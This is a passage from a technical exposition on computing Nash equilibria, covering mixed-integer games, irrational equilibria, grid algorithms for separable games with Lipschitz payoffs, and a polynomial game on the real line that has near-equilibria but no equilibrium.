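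The theorem in *The Cut-and-Play Algorithm* covers more than these cases, and the reverse direction is false for some of the games it covers. Suppose player 1 chooses a pair (h, y), either staying out with (0, 0) or entering with (h, 1) for any amount h ≥ 0. Player 2 chooses v = 0 or v = 1. Player 1 receives h(2v − 1) − y, and player 2 receives v(1 − h).

This game has no mixed equilibrium. If player 2 chooses v = 1 with probability above 1/2, player 1 can earn any amount by entering with a large enough h. Otherwise entering loses at least 1, so player 1 stays out, and player 2's only best response is then v = 1.

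In the convexified game, player 1 chooses any h ≥ 0 and any y from 0 to 1, and player 2 chooses any v from 0 to 1. One equilibrium is h = 1, y = 0 and v = 1/2. Player 1 gains nothing from h when v = 1/2 and prefers y = 0, while player 2 receives 0 for every v. But no mixture of player 1's original strategies averages to h = 1 and y = 0, because if y averages 0, player 1 never enters and h also averages 0.

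Mixtures can come as close as desired to this point. If player 1 enters with probability 0.01 and plays h = 100 when entering, the average is (1, 0.01). If player 2 mixes fifty-fifty, this is an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.01, because player 1 can gain at most the expected entry cost of 0.01 by deviating. The same construction works for every ε above 0.

*The Cut-and-Play Algorithm* includes a routine that rewrites a point of the closure as a mixture of actual actions, within a small numerical tolerance. In this game the routine would stop only because of that tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.00001, it would return a strategy of entering about once in 100,000 times with h of about 100,000, which is close to an equilibrium but is not one. The algorithm could therefore report an equilibrium where only near-equilibria exist. Its proofs of non-existence do not have this problem, because they only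 need to convert mixed equilibria to averages, not the reverse.

Hulls that are not closed arise in practice because leaders' strategy sets are unions of polyhedra. *When Nash meets Stackelberg* uses a set with such a hull in its hardness proof. The paper's algorithm also converts points of the closure into mixtures, so it needs the same qualification.

### When equilibria are irrational

An exact algorithm must also be able to write down its answer. Duguet, Harks and colleagues (2026), in *When do Mixed-Integer Games Admit Rational Equilibria?*, asked whether a game described by rational numbers that has an equilibrium must also have one made up of rational numbers. They studied equilibria in single actions, in games where each player has linear constraints and some whole-number variables, and where payoffs may contain products of two variables. The answer depends on whether a player's payoff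 contains products of that player's own variables, and on whether the constraints on one player depend on the others' choices:

| | Constraints independent of rivals | Constraints that depend on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff linear in own variables | A rational equilibrium exists if any does | All equilibria may be irrational |
| Payoff quadratic in own variables | All equilibria may be irrational | All equilibria may be irrational |

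The positive result follows from fixing the whole-number parts of all the players' choices. The equilibrium conditions on the remaining variables then define a union of finitely many rational polyhedra, and every nonempty rational polyhedron contains a rational point. The written proof compares a player's choice with finitely many alternative whole-number parts, but a player with an unbounded strategy set has infinitely many. Meyer's theorem fills this gap because it implies that the convex hull of the player's strategy set has finitely many corners and extreme unbounded directions. Checking these is enough, since payoffs are linear in the player's own variables.

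One of the counterexamples has three players and bounded strategy sets. Players 1 and 2 each decide whether to be active and, if so, choose a number y between −5 and 5. Player 3 chooses a number s between −5 and 4 and also makes a yes-or-no choice. The yes-or-no choice rules out every equilibrium except those in which only player 1 is active. In those equilibria, being inactive costs players 1 and 2 nothing, and being active costs each of them y² − sy + s + 1. The cost of being active is lowest at y = s/2, where it equals 1 + s − s²/4. This lowest cost must be exactly 0, because otherwise player 1 would prefer to be inactive or player 2 would prefer to be active. So s is 2 − 2√2 or 2 + 2√2. The second value, about 4.83, exceeds player 3's limit of 4, so s = 2 − 2√2, or about −0.83, in the only equilibrium.

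Duguet and colleagues conclude that no exact finite algorithm can exist for the other three classes in general, which is true if the algorithm must output fractions. An algorithm could instead describe s exactly as the smaller root of s² − 4s − 4. The result also doesn't rule out an algorithm that decides whether an equilibrium exists. For the class with rational equilibria, the proof gives a finite algorithm if there are only finitely many possible whole-number parts, since the algorithm can check them one by one. Duguet and colleagues leave open how to compute points close to an irrational equilibrium.

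Irrational equilibria also affect one half of the Σ₂ᵖ-completeness theorem, the proof that the existence problem belongs to Σ₂ᵖ. The 2017 paper uses the equilibrium itself as the x that must exist, so the equilibrium needs a short exact description. Two-player games with payoffs linear in each player's own variables have an equilibrium with such a description if they have any equilibrium, but games with only irrational equilibria need a further argument. The other half, the proof that the problem is at least as hard as everything in Σ₂ᵖ, is unaffected.

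### Recent algorithms

Other algorithms from 2025 and 2026 mostly assume bounded strategy sets. *Branch-and-Cut for Mixed-Integer Nash Equilibrium Problems* (2025) assumes that the set of feasible choices is bounded, and its proof that the algorithm finishes depends on this. In *Computing Equilibria in Integer Programming Games with Shared Constraints*, Hao, Lee and colleagues (2026) study games in which one player's choice can use up capacity that another player needs, and assume finitely many combinations of actions. They tested their algorithm on 3,300 games and proved that 16 of them have no equilibrium in single actions. By Nash's theorem, a finite game without shared constraints has a mixed equilibrium even if it has none in single actions, whereas the game with payoffs (1 − z)w and cz has no equilibrium of either kind when c is negative.

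## Polynomial payoffs on a bounded interval: what a limit on the rate of change gives

On compact strategy sets, a game with continuous payoffs always has an equilibrium, but finding it can take any amount of work. How much depends on what an algorithm knows about the payoffs. Stein and colleagues studied this with a two-player game in which player 1 chooses x and player 2 chooses y, both from −1 to 1. They earn

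u₁ = 2xy + 3y³ − 2x³ − x − 3x²y²

u₂ = 2x²y² − 4y³ − x² + 4y + x²y

### Solving the game by hand

Player 2's payoff depends on x only through x². If s is the average of x² under player 1's strategy, player 2 expects

4y − 4y³ + s(2y² + y − 1).

For every s from 0 to 1, this has a single maximum at y = (s + √(s² + 3s + 12))/6, which rises from 0.577 at s = 0 to 0.833 at s = 1. Player 2 therefore has exactly one best response and never randomises in equilibrium.

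Against any such y, player 1's payoff has two local maxima, one at the endpoint x = −1 and one at an x between 0.06 and 0.14. The endpoint gives the higher payoff if y is below 0.7166, and the other maximum does if y is above 0.7166. No pair of single actions is an equilibrium, and best-response iteration follows a cycle. If player 1 starts at −1, player 2 switches to 0.833, player 1 to 0.134, player 2 to 0.582, and player 1 returns to −1.

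In the only equilibrium, player 2 chooses 0.7166, which makes player 1 indifferent between −1 and 0.1149. Player 1 chooses −1 with probability 0.5532 and 0.1149 with probability 0.4468. This gives s = 0.559, and player 2's best response to this is 0.7166. The expected payoffs are 1.13 for player 1 and 1.81 for player 2.

Stein and colleagues found this equilibrium numerically. Their method sets an upper bound on the payoff each player can get from any action, and maximises the players' total expected payoff minus the sum of these bounds. This difference is never positive, and it is zero exactly at an equilibrium. The standard solver they used was unreliable because the problem has many local maxima that are not global.

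Votroubek (2026), in *Algorithms and Iterative Methods for Infinite Games*, solved the game again with a different algorithm and obtained probabilities of 0.5581 and 0.4419. Against these probabilities, player 2 can gain about 0.00001 by moving slightly away from 0.7166, so the probabilities and 0.7166 together form an ε-equilibrium very close to the exact one.

### Why finitely many actions are enough

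A game is separable if its strategy sets are compact and its payoffs have the sum-of-products form that Cut-and-Play requires, with continuous functions as the factors. Every finite game is separable, and so is every game with polynomial payoffs on bounded closed intervals. In the example, player 1's functions are 1, x, x² and x³, and player 2's are 1, y, y² and y³.

The moments of a mixed strategy are the averages of x, x², x³ and so on. Since the players randomise independently, the average of x²y² is the average of x² times the average of y². Expected payoffs therefore depend only on the moments, so a player can replace a mixed strategy with any other that has the same moments. For example, the uniform distribution from −1 to 1 gives x, x² and x³ averages of 0, 1/3 and 0. A fifty-fifty mixture of −1/√3 and 1/√3 (about ±0.577) gives the same averages with only two actions.

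Carathéodory's theorem shows that such a replacement always exists. It states that any weighted average of points in d-dimensional space is also a weighted average of at most d + 1 of those points. In a plane, every point inside a polygon lies in a triangle formed by three of its corners. Each action x corresponds to the point (1, x, x², x³) in four dimensions, and the moments of a mixed strategy are a weighted average of such points, so five actions are enough to reproduce them. Because the strategy sets are compact, this also works for strategies that spread their probability over infinitely many actions.

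Together with Glicksberg's theorem, this means that every separable game has an equilibrium in which each player uses finitely many actions. A continuous game that is not separable may have no such equilibrium. In 1952 Gross constructed a zero-sum game whose payoffs are ratios of polynomials and whose only equilibrium has both players randomise according to the Cantor distribution. This distribution gives every single action probability zero, so it needs infinitely many actions.

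### Rank

The bound of five does not depend on how the moments enter the payoffs. Stein and colleagues define a player's rank as, roughly, the number of independent averages of that player's strategy that affect the other players' payoffs. In the example, u₂ contains x only as x², so player 1 has rank 1. Player 2 has rank 3, because u₁ contains y, y² and y³.

Their main theorem states that for every equilibrium of a separable game, there is another with the same payoffs in which each player uses at most one more action than his or her rank. In the example, this lowers the bound from five actions each to two for player 1 and four for player 2.

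To prove this for player 1, suppose they mix many actions in an equilibrium. The average of x² lies between the smallest and the largest x² in the support, so some mixture of those two actions has the same average. Switching to this mixture leaves player 2's payoffs unchanged, so player 2's strategy is still a best response. Both actions were already best responses for player 1, so the new mixture is too, and the players are still in equilibrium. The same argument for player 2 uses Carathéodory's theorem in three dimensions and gives four actions.

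The bound for player 2 can be lowered further. The term 3y³ in u₁ adds the same amount to player 1's payoff whatever x is, so removing it does not change any best response or equilibrium. Without it, u₁ contains only y and y², so player 2 has rank 2 and needs at most three actions.

Gaussian quadrature, a technique from numerical integration, gives a smaller bound for this game. Two well-chosen points can reproduce the averages of y, y² and y³ under any distribution on an interval, so two actions are enough for either player. But these points may lie outside the original support, so they may be unavailable if the players can only use actions from a grid. The rank bound still holds on a grid, because it only uses actions from the original support, and removing actions from a game never raises its rank. Stein and colleagues note that some of Karlin's earlier bounds for polynomial games also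 don't hold on grids.

Rank measures how complicated the payoffs are, regardless of how many actions the players have. If the players in Odds and Evens may name any number up to R, the payoffs depend only on whether each number is odd or even. Both players have rank 1 for every R, so two actions each are enough for an equilibrium. In the larger-number game with numbers up to N, the rank is N − 1, even though each player uses a single action in the only equilibrium. Stein and colleagues also prove that a game with continuous payoffs on compact sets has finite rank exactly when it is separable.

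### The grid algorithm

Stein and colleagues use the rank in an algorithm that finds an ε-equilibrium of any two-player separable game with Lipschitz payoffs. For strategy sets from −1 to 1, it works as follows:

1. Divide each player's interval into equal pieces of length at most 2ε/L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of that player's payoff, and keep only the midpoint of each piece. This takes L/ε points, rounded up.
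2. Calculate the payoffs for every pair of grid points, which gives a finite game.
3. List every pair of possible supports, with at most one more action for each player than that player's rank.
4. For each pair, use a linear program to look for probabilities that make every action in each support at least as good as every other grid point. Stop when one succeeds.

Some pair must succeed, because the finite game has an equilibrium and the finite game's rank is no higher than the original game's. The conditions in step 4 are linear because each player's expected payoff from an action is a weighted sum of the opponent's probabilities. With three players, this payoff would contain products of two opponents' probabilities, and linear programming would no longer apply.

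The equilibrium of the finite game is an ε-equilibrium of the original game, by the grid argument from the first section. Every action is at most ε/L away from a grid point, so deviating to that action gains at most L·(ε/L) = ε.

In the example, the rate at which u₁ changes with x is 2y − 6x² − 1 − 6xy². Its largest absolute value is 15, at x = 1 and y = −1. The rate at which u₂ changes with y is 4x²y − 12y² + 4 + x². Its largest absolute value is 11, at x = ±1 and y = −1. For ε = 0.1, the grids therefore have 150 points for player 1 and 110 for player 2.

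Player 1 has 11,325 possible supports of one or two actions, and player 2 has 5,995,110 supports of one to four actions, which gives about 6.8 × 10¹⁰ pairs. If each player could use up to five actions, there would be about 7.9 × 10¹⁶ pairs, so using the rank makes the search more than a million times smaller.

The running time is polynomial in 1/ε when the rank is fixed, and polynomial in the rank when ε is fixed, but the exponents can be large. In the example, the two supports can contain up to six actions in total, so the number of pairs grows with the sixth power of 1/ε and reaches about 6.9 × 10¹⁶ at ε = 0.01. Even at ε = 0.1, checking every pair at a thousand linear programs per second would take more than two years. Starting with the smallest supports helps a great deal, since there are only about 69 million pairs in which both players use at most two actions.

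The guarantee of 0.1 is also pessimistic here. At the equilibrium of the finite game, the largest gain available to either player is less than 0.02, and it comes from player 1 moving from the lowest grid point, about −0.993, to −1.

### Longer intervals

The size of the grid depends on the length of the interval and on the Lipschitz constant, and for polynomial payoffs both grow with the interval. If the players may choose any number from −R to R, the Lipschitz constant of u₁ is 6R³ + 6R² + 2R + 1, and player 1's grid needs R times this number divided by ε. For ε = 0.1:

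| R | Lipschitz constant of u₁ | Grid points for player 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 150 |
| 10 | 6,621 | 662,100 |
| 100 | 6,060,201 | 6,060,201,000 |

No finite grid is enough for the whole line, because actions can be arbitrarily far from every grid point and the Lipschitz constant has no upper limit.

A very fine grid on a long interval would not help, because the solutions of the truncated games become worse approximations as the interval grows. With R = 10, player 2 chooses −10 and player 1 chooses about −0.035 in equilibrium. The payoff of −4y³ from a large negative y is now much greater than anything player 2 can earn near 0.7. In the full game, player 2 could gain about 1,320 by moving from −10 to −11, and the gain from moving one unit below −R increases with R. The full game has no equilibrium in strategies with finitely many actions, because player 2 can always earn more by choosing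 a lower number.

### Running time and finite time

Stein and colleagues point out that the grid algorithm also works with a Hölder condition, and that bounding its running time seems to require an explicit limit on how quickly payoffs can change. In 2020, Carvalho and colleagues cited this remark in a stronger form, saying that such a limit seems necessary to guarantee that an algorithm computes an equilibrium in finite time. The original remark may be right even if the stronger version is wrong, because an algorithm can be certain to finish even if nobody can tell in advance how long it will take.

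The stronger version is wrong for ε-equilibria on compact strategy sets. A continuous payoff on compact sets is uniformly continuous, as the first section explained, so for every ε some finite grid is fine enough. An algorithm does not need to know in advance how fine that is. It can start with 10 points, find an equilibrium of the finite game, and calculate each player's best response in the original game. If no player can gain more than ε by switching to that response, it stops. Otherwise it doubles the number of points and repeats. The grid eventually becomes fine enough, so the algorithm stops with an ε-equilibrium.

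Kroupa and Votroubek (2021), in *Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games*, studied a version of the sampled generation method in which every player adds a best response in each round. They proved that, for any ε above 0, it stops after finitely many rounds with an ε-equilibrium. The result holds for any number of players and any continuous payoffs on compact sets. This includes Gross's game, which has no exact equilibrium with finitely many actions. *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2020) had proved the result for two-player zero-sum games and left the speed of convergence open.

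If an algorithm has a Lipschitz constant for the payoffs, it can choose a fine enough grid before it starts, and the same grid works for every game with the same strategy sets and constant. Continuity alone guarantees a suitable grid for each game, but no single grid works for all continuous games. The constant also limits the number of rounds in the sampled generation method, because each new action must be more than ε/L away from that player's earlier ones.

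A modulus of continuity expresses such a limit in general form, giving the most that a payoff can change over a distance δ. It is Lδ for a Lipschitz payoff and Lδ^α for a Hölder payoff. Benning (2025), in *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization*, uses it to extend the standard results on optimising Lipschitz functions. Any known modulus that shrinks to zero with δ is enough to choose a grid.

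Every polynomial on a bounded interval satisfies the Lipschitz condition, and its coefficients give a constant directly. Adding up the absolute values of the coefficients in the formula for u₁'s rate of change gives 2 + 6 + 1 + 6 = 15, which is exact in this case. The same method gives 21 for u₂, where the true value is 11, so the grid would be larger than necessary but still correct.

### A game with infinitely steep payoffs

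Hölder payoffs can require much finer grids than Lipschitz payoffs. To keep the change in payoff within ε, every strategy must be within (ε/L)^(1/α) of a grid point. With L = 1 and ε = 0.01, the grid from −1 to 1 needs 100 points if α = 1 and 10,000 if α = 1/2.

Votroubek gives an example with α = 1/2. Player 1 chooses x and player 2 chooses y, both from 0 to 1, and they earn −√|x − y| and −√|x − tan y| respectively. Player 1's best choice is x = y, and player 2's is y = arctan x. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. Both payoffs become infinitely steep at their peaks, so neither is Lipschitz.

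The version of the sampled generation method that adds best responses needed 14,424 rounds to reach ε = 0.001 when both players started at 1. A hand calculation gives a similar number. The players take turns moving, and every two rounds the current number x is replaced by arctan x, which is about x − x³/3 when x is small. After k replacements, x is about √(3/(2k)). The player who moves next can gain about √(x³/3), which falls below 0.001 when x is about 0.0144. This takes about 7,200 replacements, or 14,400 rounds.

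Votroubek reports that the possible gain and the distance between successive strategies both fall in proportion to n^(−3/2) after n rounds. This calculation confirms the rate for the distance, but the gain is the square root of a distance, so it falls only in proportion to n^(−3/4).

A grid that guarantees ε = 0.001 in this game needs 500,000 points for player 1 alone. The sampled generation method used far fewer actions, but its finite-termination theorem gave no way to predict how many rounds it would need.

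### A spike between the grid points

If an algorithm can only calculate payoffs at individual points, continuity is not enough even to guarantee that it ever knows it has finished. Suppose player 1 in the polynomial game receives an extra payoff of

max(0, 5 − 1000·|x − 0.2|).

This is a spike of height 5 at x = 0.2 and is zero outside the interval from 0.195 to 0.205. The nearest points on player 1's 150-point grid are about 0.193 and 0.207, so the spike changes no payoff in the finite game. The grid algorithm with L = 15 would return the same strategies and report an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.1, but player 1 could now gain almost 5 by choosing 0.2.

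The new game is still separable with ranks 1 and 3, because the spike does not depend on y and does not affect player 2. Low rank therefore can't replace a limit on how fast payoffs change. The spike raises the Lipschitz constant of u₁ from 15 to about 1,000, and an algorithm given this constant would use about 10,000 points and find the spike.

The same construction works against any fixed number of evaluations. Suppose an algorithm evaluates a payoff at n points, possibly choosing each point based on earlier results, and every result is 0. A spike of any height, if narrow enough, fits in a gap between the points. The algorithm gets the same results with or without the spike, so it gives the same answer in both cases, and that answer is badly wrong in one of them.

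Choosing the points at random does not solve the problem. If the spike has 100n possible positions that do not overlap, n points can hit at most one position in a hundred, so there is a position that they all miss with probability at least 0.99. Malherbe and Vayatis (2017), in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions*, prove more generally that for any algorithm, any number of evaluations and any amount C, there is a Lipschitz function on which the algorithm's best result is almost certainly at least C below the maximum.

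If an algorithm doesn't know the Lipschitz constant, the best value it finds approaches the maximum of every Lipschitz function if and only if its evaluation points eventually come arbitrarily close to every point of the set. Such an algorithm converges in the long run, but it cannot certify at any stage how close it is. The grid-doubling algorithm above can do this only because it calculates exact best responses, which requires finding the highest point of a function over the whole interval.

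### How many evaluations are necessary

When L is known, a hidden spike cannot be both narrow and high. Suppose an algorithm evaluates a payoff at n points from −1 to 1. Some action is at least 1/n away from all of them, and a spike centred there with slope L can reach a height of L/n without changing any of the evaluated payoffs. This height exceeds ε if n < L/ε. An algorithm that evaluates fixed or deterministically chosen points therefore needs at least L/ε evaluations to guarantee an error of at most ε, which is the size of the grid that Stein and colleagues use. For player 1's payoff in the original game, this is 150 evaluations.

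This minimum applies to an algorithm that is given no prior information about the payoff except L. Randomisation can lower it only by a constant factor. Malherbe and Vayatis, adapting a result by Bull, show that the expected error after n evaluations on this interval is at least L/(8n) for some function with constant L. With L = 15 and ε = 0.1, at least 19 evaluations are still needed. Benning points out that derivatives do not help in the worst case either, because every evaluation can return zero for the payoff and all its derivatives.

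If each action consists of d numbers, the error shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/d), so the number of evaluations needed for an error of ε grows like (L/ε)^d. If L/ε is 150 and d is 10, reaching that error requires on the order of 10²¹ evaluations.

Many payoffs are easier to maximize than the worst case. Malherbe and Vayatis's LIPO algorithm uses L to skip points that cannot be the maximum. If L = 15 and the payoff at some point is 3 below the best result so far, no action within 0.2 of that point can beat that result. When the payoff has a single peak and falls at least in proportion to the distance from it, LIPO's error shrinks almost exponentially with the number of evaluations.

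Two other papers use "Lipschitz" for different conditions. *Lipschitz Continuity and Approximate Equilibria* (2015) shows that if a game of the kind it studies has an equilibrium, it also has an ε-equilibrium in which each player averages a limited number of strategies with equal weights. That number grows in proportion to λ²/ε², where λ is the Lipschitz constant. In *Lower Bounds for the Query Complexity of Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* (2021), the constant limits how much one player's deviation can change another player's payoff. It does not limit how steep a payoff is in the player's own action, so it does not help to choose a grid.

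### Algorithms that do without a grid

Some games with polynomial payoffs can be solved without a grid. Parrilo showed that a two-player zero-sum game with polynomial payoffs on intervals can be solved with a single semidefinite program, an optimisation problem over matrices that computers can solve efficiently. The unknowns are the moments of the players' strategies. Votroubek used a more general version of this approach to solve the game in which player 1 earns 2xy² − x² − y and player 2 earns the opposite. Finding the equilibrium, x ≈ 0.4 and y ≈ 0.63, took less than 10 milliseconds.

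For zero-sum polynomial games with more variables, Laraki and Lasserre use a sequence of increasingly large semidefinite programs whose solutions approach the exact one. *Max-Min Bilinear Completely Positive Programs* (2026) develops a related sequence for a wider class of problems and gives conditions under which it reaches the exact solution in finitely many steps. These methods do not apply directly to the example of Stein and colleagues because it is not zero-sum.

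Other algorithms rely on calculating best responses. *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle* (2023) studies algorithms that solve infinite games by repeatedly optimising over the available actions. They may need exponentially many rounds in the worst case but often finish much sooner. Votroubek calculates best responses with software that searches the whole strategy set, and warns that convergence is no longer guaranteed if the software only searches locally.

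The polynomial game shows how a local search can go wrong. At each of the following pairs, neither player can gain by moving a short distance:

| x | y | Best gain from a larger move |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | Player 2 gains 2.24 by moving to 0.833 |
| −1 | 0.833 | Player 1 gains 0.80 by moving to 0.134 |
| 0.065 | 0.578 | Player 1 gains 0.83 by moving to −1 |

None of them is an equilibrium. Some recent algorithms aim only for points that satisfy local conditions of this kind. For example, *STON'R Converges to First-Order Nash Equilibria of Multiplayer Games* (2026) proves convergence to points where no player can improve to first order, meaning that a small change in a player's own action brings no gain proportional to the size of the change. All three pairs in the table meet this condition, so an algorithm with this guarantee could stop at any of them.

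## A polynomial game on the whole line: near-equilibria but no equilibrium

A game with polynomial payoffs on bounded intervals always has an equilibrium in which each player uses finitely many actions. If one player can choose any real number, the game may have no equilibrium, even if it has an ε-equilibrium for every ε above 0. The zero-sum game below is a made-up example, not one from the literature, that illustrates this with as few terms as possible.

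Player 1 chooses any real number x, player 2 chooses y from −1 to 1, and player 1 receives from player 2 the amount

−x² + y(x⁴ − 1).

The term −x² penalises player 1 for moving away from 0. The other term works like a bet on whether x⁴ is above 1, and player 2 chooses the bet's size and direction.

### Why there is no equilibrium

The payoff is linear in y, so only the average b of player 2's strategy matters. If b is positive, player 1's payoff from x grows without bound, like bx⁴, so player 1 has no best response. If b is 0 or negative, both −x² and bx⁴ are highest at x = 0, so x = 0 is the only best response.

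In an equilibrium, player 1 must therefore play x = 0, and b must be at most 0. But if x = 0, player 2 receives y, and the only best response is y = 1. Then b = 1, which contradicts b being at most 0, so no equilibrium exists. This argument assumes that player 1's expected payoff is finite. The infinite case needs a separate argument, given below.

### Near-equilibria

Suppose player 1 chooses a large number n with probability 1/n⁴ and 0 otherwise, while player 2 chooses y = 0. The average of x⁴ is n⁴ · 1/n⁴ = 1, so player 2 receives the same amount for every y and cannot gain by switching. The average of x² is n²/n⁴ = 1/n², so player 1 receives −1/n². Player 1's best reply to y = 0 is x = 0, which gives 0, a gain of 1/n². The strategies are therefore an ε-equilibrium with ε = 1/n².

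| n | Probability of n | Average of x² | Average of x⁴ | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/16 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1/10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1/100,000,000 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 |

Player 1 can guarantee −1/n² for any n, and player 2 can hold player 1 to at most 0 by choosing y = 0. The game therefore has value 0, which is why it has near-equilibria, unlike the larger-number game. But no strategy guarantees player 1 a payoff of 0, because only x = 0 earns 0 against y = 0, and x = 0 earns −1 against y = 1.

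When ε is small, player 1 must use large actions in any ε-equilibrium. Let s be the average of x² and t the average of x⁴ in an ε-equilibrium with ε below 1. The average b cannot be positive, because player 1 could then gain any amount. Player 1 gains at least s by switching to x = 0, so s is at most ε. If t is below 1, player 2 gains at least 1 − t by switching to y = 1, so t is at least 1 − ε. If player 1's actions never exceed M in absolute value, then x⁴ ≤ M²x² for each of them, so t ≤ M²s. Hence M is at least √((1 − ε)/ε). For ε = 0.01 this bound is about 9.95, so the largest action in the strategy with n = 10 is barely larger than necessary.

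### Probability that escapes to infinity

As n grows, player 1's strategy approaches the single action x = 0 in the usual sense, meaning that the average of every bounded continuous function of x approaches its value at 0. But x⁴ is unbounded, and its average stays at 1 even though x⁴ is 0 at x = 0. This happens because a shrinking amount of probability moves out to infinity while its contribution to the payoff stays fixed. In the larger-number game, all of the probability moved out to infinity, so the limit was not a distribution. Here the limit is a distribution, but its payoffs differ from the limit of the payoffs.

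The moments of player 1's strategy, which are the averages of 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴, are (1, 1/n³, 1/n², 1/n, 1), and they approach (1, 0, 0, 0, 1). No distribution has these limiting moments, because if x² averages 0, then x is always 0 and x⁴ also averages 0. Henrion, Naldi and Safey El Din (2023), in *Algebraic certificates for the truncated moment problem*, use the same vector to show that the set of attainable moments on the real line is not closed. Their strategies split the probability of the large action evenly between n and −n, so the odd moments are exactly 0.

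Only the averages of x² and x⁴ affect payoffs in this game, so the attainable set can be drawn in a plane as pairs (s, t) of these averages. A pair with s > 0 is attainable if t ≥ s², because player 1 can choose √(t/s) with probability s²/t and 0 otherwise. The only other attainable pair is (0, 0). The missing points are those directly above (0, 0), such as (0, 1), which is the limit of the pairs given by the near-equilibrium strategies.

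Stein and colleagues rely on compactness at this point in their proof that finitely many actions are enough. They first show that the moments of any mixed strategy lie in the closure of the convex hull of the single actions' moments. If the strategy set is compact, the single actions' moments form a compact set, and their convex hull is also compact because the space has finitely many dimensions. The hull is therefore already closed. On the whole line, the closure adds the points above (0, 0).

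In this game, the conclusion about finite supports still holds without compactness, since mixing two actions can produce every attainable pair. However, the game has no equilibrium. If player 1 could choose the missing pair (0, 1), it would form an equilibrium with y = 0, because player 1 would receive 0, the highest payoff possible against y = 0, and player 2 would be indifferent.

*The multidimensional truncated Moment Problem* (2017) shows that the set of all moment vectors is closed if the moment vectors of weighted single actions form a closed set. This condition always holds on a compact set. On the whole line, the action n with weight 1/n⁴ has moments (1/n⁴, 1/n³, 1/n², 1/n, 1), which approach (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) as n grows. No weighted action has these limiting moments, because the total probability is 0 but the fourth moment is 1. *Ten Lectures on the Moment Problem* (2020) gives the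 corresponding example for second moments, (0, 0, 1), and describes the difficulty as possible "atoms at infinity".

### The truncated games

Now limit x to the interval from −R to R, with R at least 1. The truncated game has an equilibrium in which player 1 chooses R with probability 1/R⁴ and 0 otherwise, and player 2 chooses y = 1/R². Against this y, player 1 receives

−x² + (x⁴ − 1)/R² = −1/R² − x²(1 − x²/R²).

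The last term is 0 at x = 0 and x = R and lowers the payoff in between, so both actions are best responses. The average of x⁴ is 1, so player 2 is indifferent. Player 1 receives −1/R². For R above 1 this is the only equilibrium, except that player 1 may divide the probability of R between R and −R, and player 2 may use any mixture that averages 1/R². If y averaged more than 1/R², player 1 would always choose R or −R and player 2 would switch to −1. If y averaged less, player 1 would always choose 0 and player 2 would switch to 1.

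As R grows, player 1's strategy approaches x = 0 and player 2's approaches y = 0. The pair (0, 0) is not an equilibrium, because player 2 can gain 1 by switching to y = 1. At each finite R, the same switch gains nothing, because the rare choice of R exactly offsets that gain. The payoff −1/R² does approach 0, the value of the full game.

The truncated equilibria are also poor approximations in the full game. Since y = 1/R² is positive, player 1 can gain an arbitrarily large amount by moving far enough beyond R. With R = 10, moving to x = 20 gains 1,200. Replacing y = 1/R² with y = 0 gives an ε-equilibrium with ε = 1/R². At R = 10, changing player 2's action by 0.01 therefore turns a pair of strategies that is not an ε-equilibrium for any ε into one with ε = 0.01.

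### Undefined expected payoffs

On unbounded sets, a mixed strategy can have infinite moments. Suppose player 1 chooses x = 2 with probability 15/16, x = 4 with probability 15/256, and in general x = 2ᵏ with probability 15/16ᵏ. These probabilities add up to 1, and the average of x² is 5. But each possible value of x adds 15 to the average of x⁴, which is therefore infinite. Player 1's expected payoff is −5 against y = 0, +∞ against y = 1 and −∞ against y = −1.

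If player 2 mixes 1 and −1 with equal probability, player 1's expected payoff is undefined. Averaging over y first gives −x² for each x, and so −5 overall. Averaging over x first gives half of +∞ plus half of −∞, which has no value. Adding the probability-weighted payoffs one by one gives a total that depends on the order. If we add the terms for y = 1 and y = −1 together for each x in turn, the sum approaches −5. If we keep the y = 1 terms one value of x ahead of the y = −1 terms, it approaches 2.5.

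Infinite payoffs also break the rule that every action in an equilibrium strategy's support must be a best response. Against y = 0.5, the strategy above earns player 1 an infinite expected payoff, so no deviation can improve on it, even though no single action is a best response. There is still no equilibrium. Player 2 loses an infinite amount at y = 0.5 and would switch to −1. If b is 0 or negative, a strategy with an infinite fourth moment earns player 1 less than x = 0 does.

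*Continuity of Equilibria for Two-Person Zero-Sum Games with Noncompact Action Sets* (Feinberg, Kasyanov and Zgurovsky, 2016) shows that undefined payoffs can occur in games that look harmless. In one example, two players each name a positive whole number, and the player with the larger number a pays the other 6ᵃ · 4ᵇ, where b is the smaller number. Both players naming 1 is an equilibrium. If one player names each number n with probability 11/12ⁿ, that player's expected payoff is finite and at least −22 against any fixed number. But if the opponent names each n with probability 1/2ⁿ, the expected gains and the expected losses are both infinite, so the expected payoff does not exist.

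Game theorists usually exclude such cases in one of these ways:

- They assume that payoffs have an upper or a lower limit over all combinations of actions. Gains and losses then cannot both be infinite.
- They allow only mixtures of finitely many actions. *The Cut-and-Play Algorithm* defines mixed strategies as distributions over separate actions, which by itself would still allow the strategy with infinitely many powers of 2, but its proofs use finite mixtures.
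- For polynomial payoffs, they require finite moments up to the degree of the polynomial, which is 4 in player 1's action here.
- They allow only "safe" strategies, whose expected payoff exists against every strategy of the opponent. Feinberg and colleagues define an equilibrium as a pair of safe strategies.

The polynomial game has no equilibrium under any of these restrictions on strategies, but it still has near-equilibria in which each player uses one or two actions.

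### Conditions that restore an equilibrium

Feinberg and colleagues also assume that a player's payoff has an upper bound against each single action of the opponent, though the bound may depend on that action. The polynomial game violates this assumption because player 1's payoff has no upper bound against any positive y. As a result, player 2's fifty-fifty mixture of 1 and −1 is not safe, whereas under the assumption every mixture of finitely many actions is safe.

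Their theorem on values adds two conditions for one of the players. That player's cost must never jump upwards in the limit as their action converges, and the opponent must have some action against which the player's choices that keep the cost below any given level form a compact set. The game then has a value, in a version that considers only safe strategies for the opponent, and the player has a strategy that secures it. Player 1 in the polynomial game meets both added conditions, because the cost is continuous and, against y = 0, equals x², which stays below a given level only on a bounded interval. Yet player 1 has no strategy that secures the value of 0, so the theorem would be false without the assumption of an upper limit.

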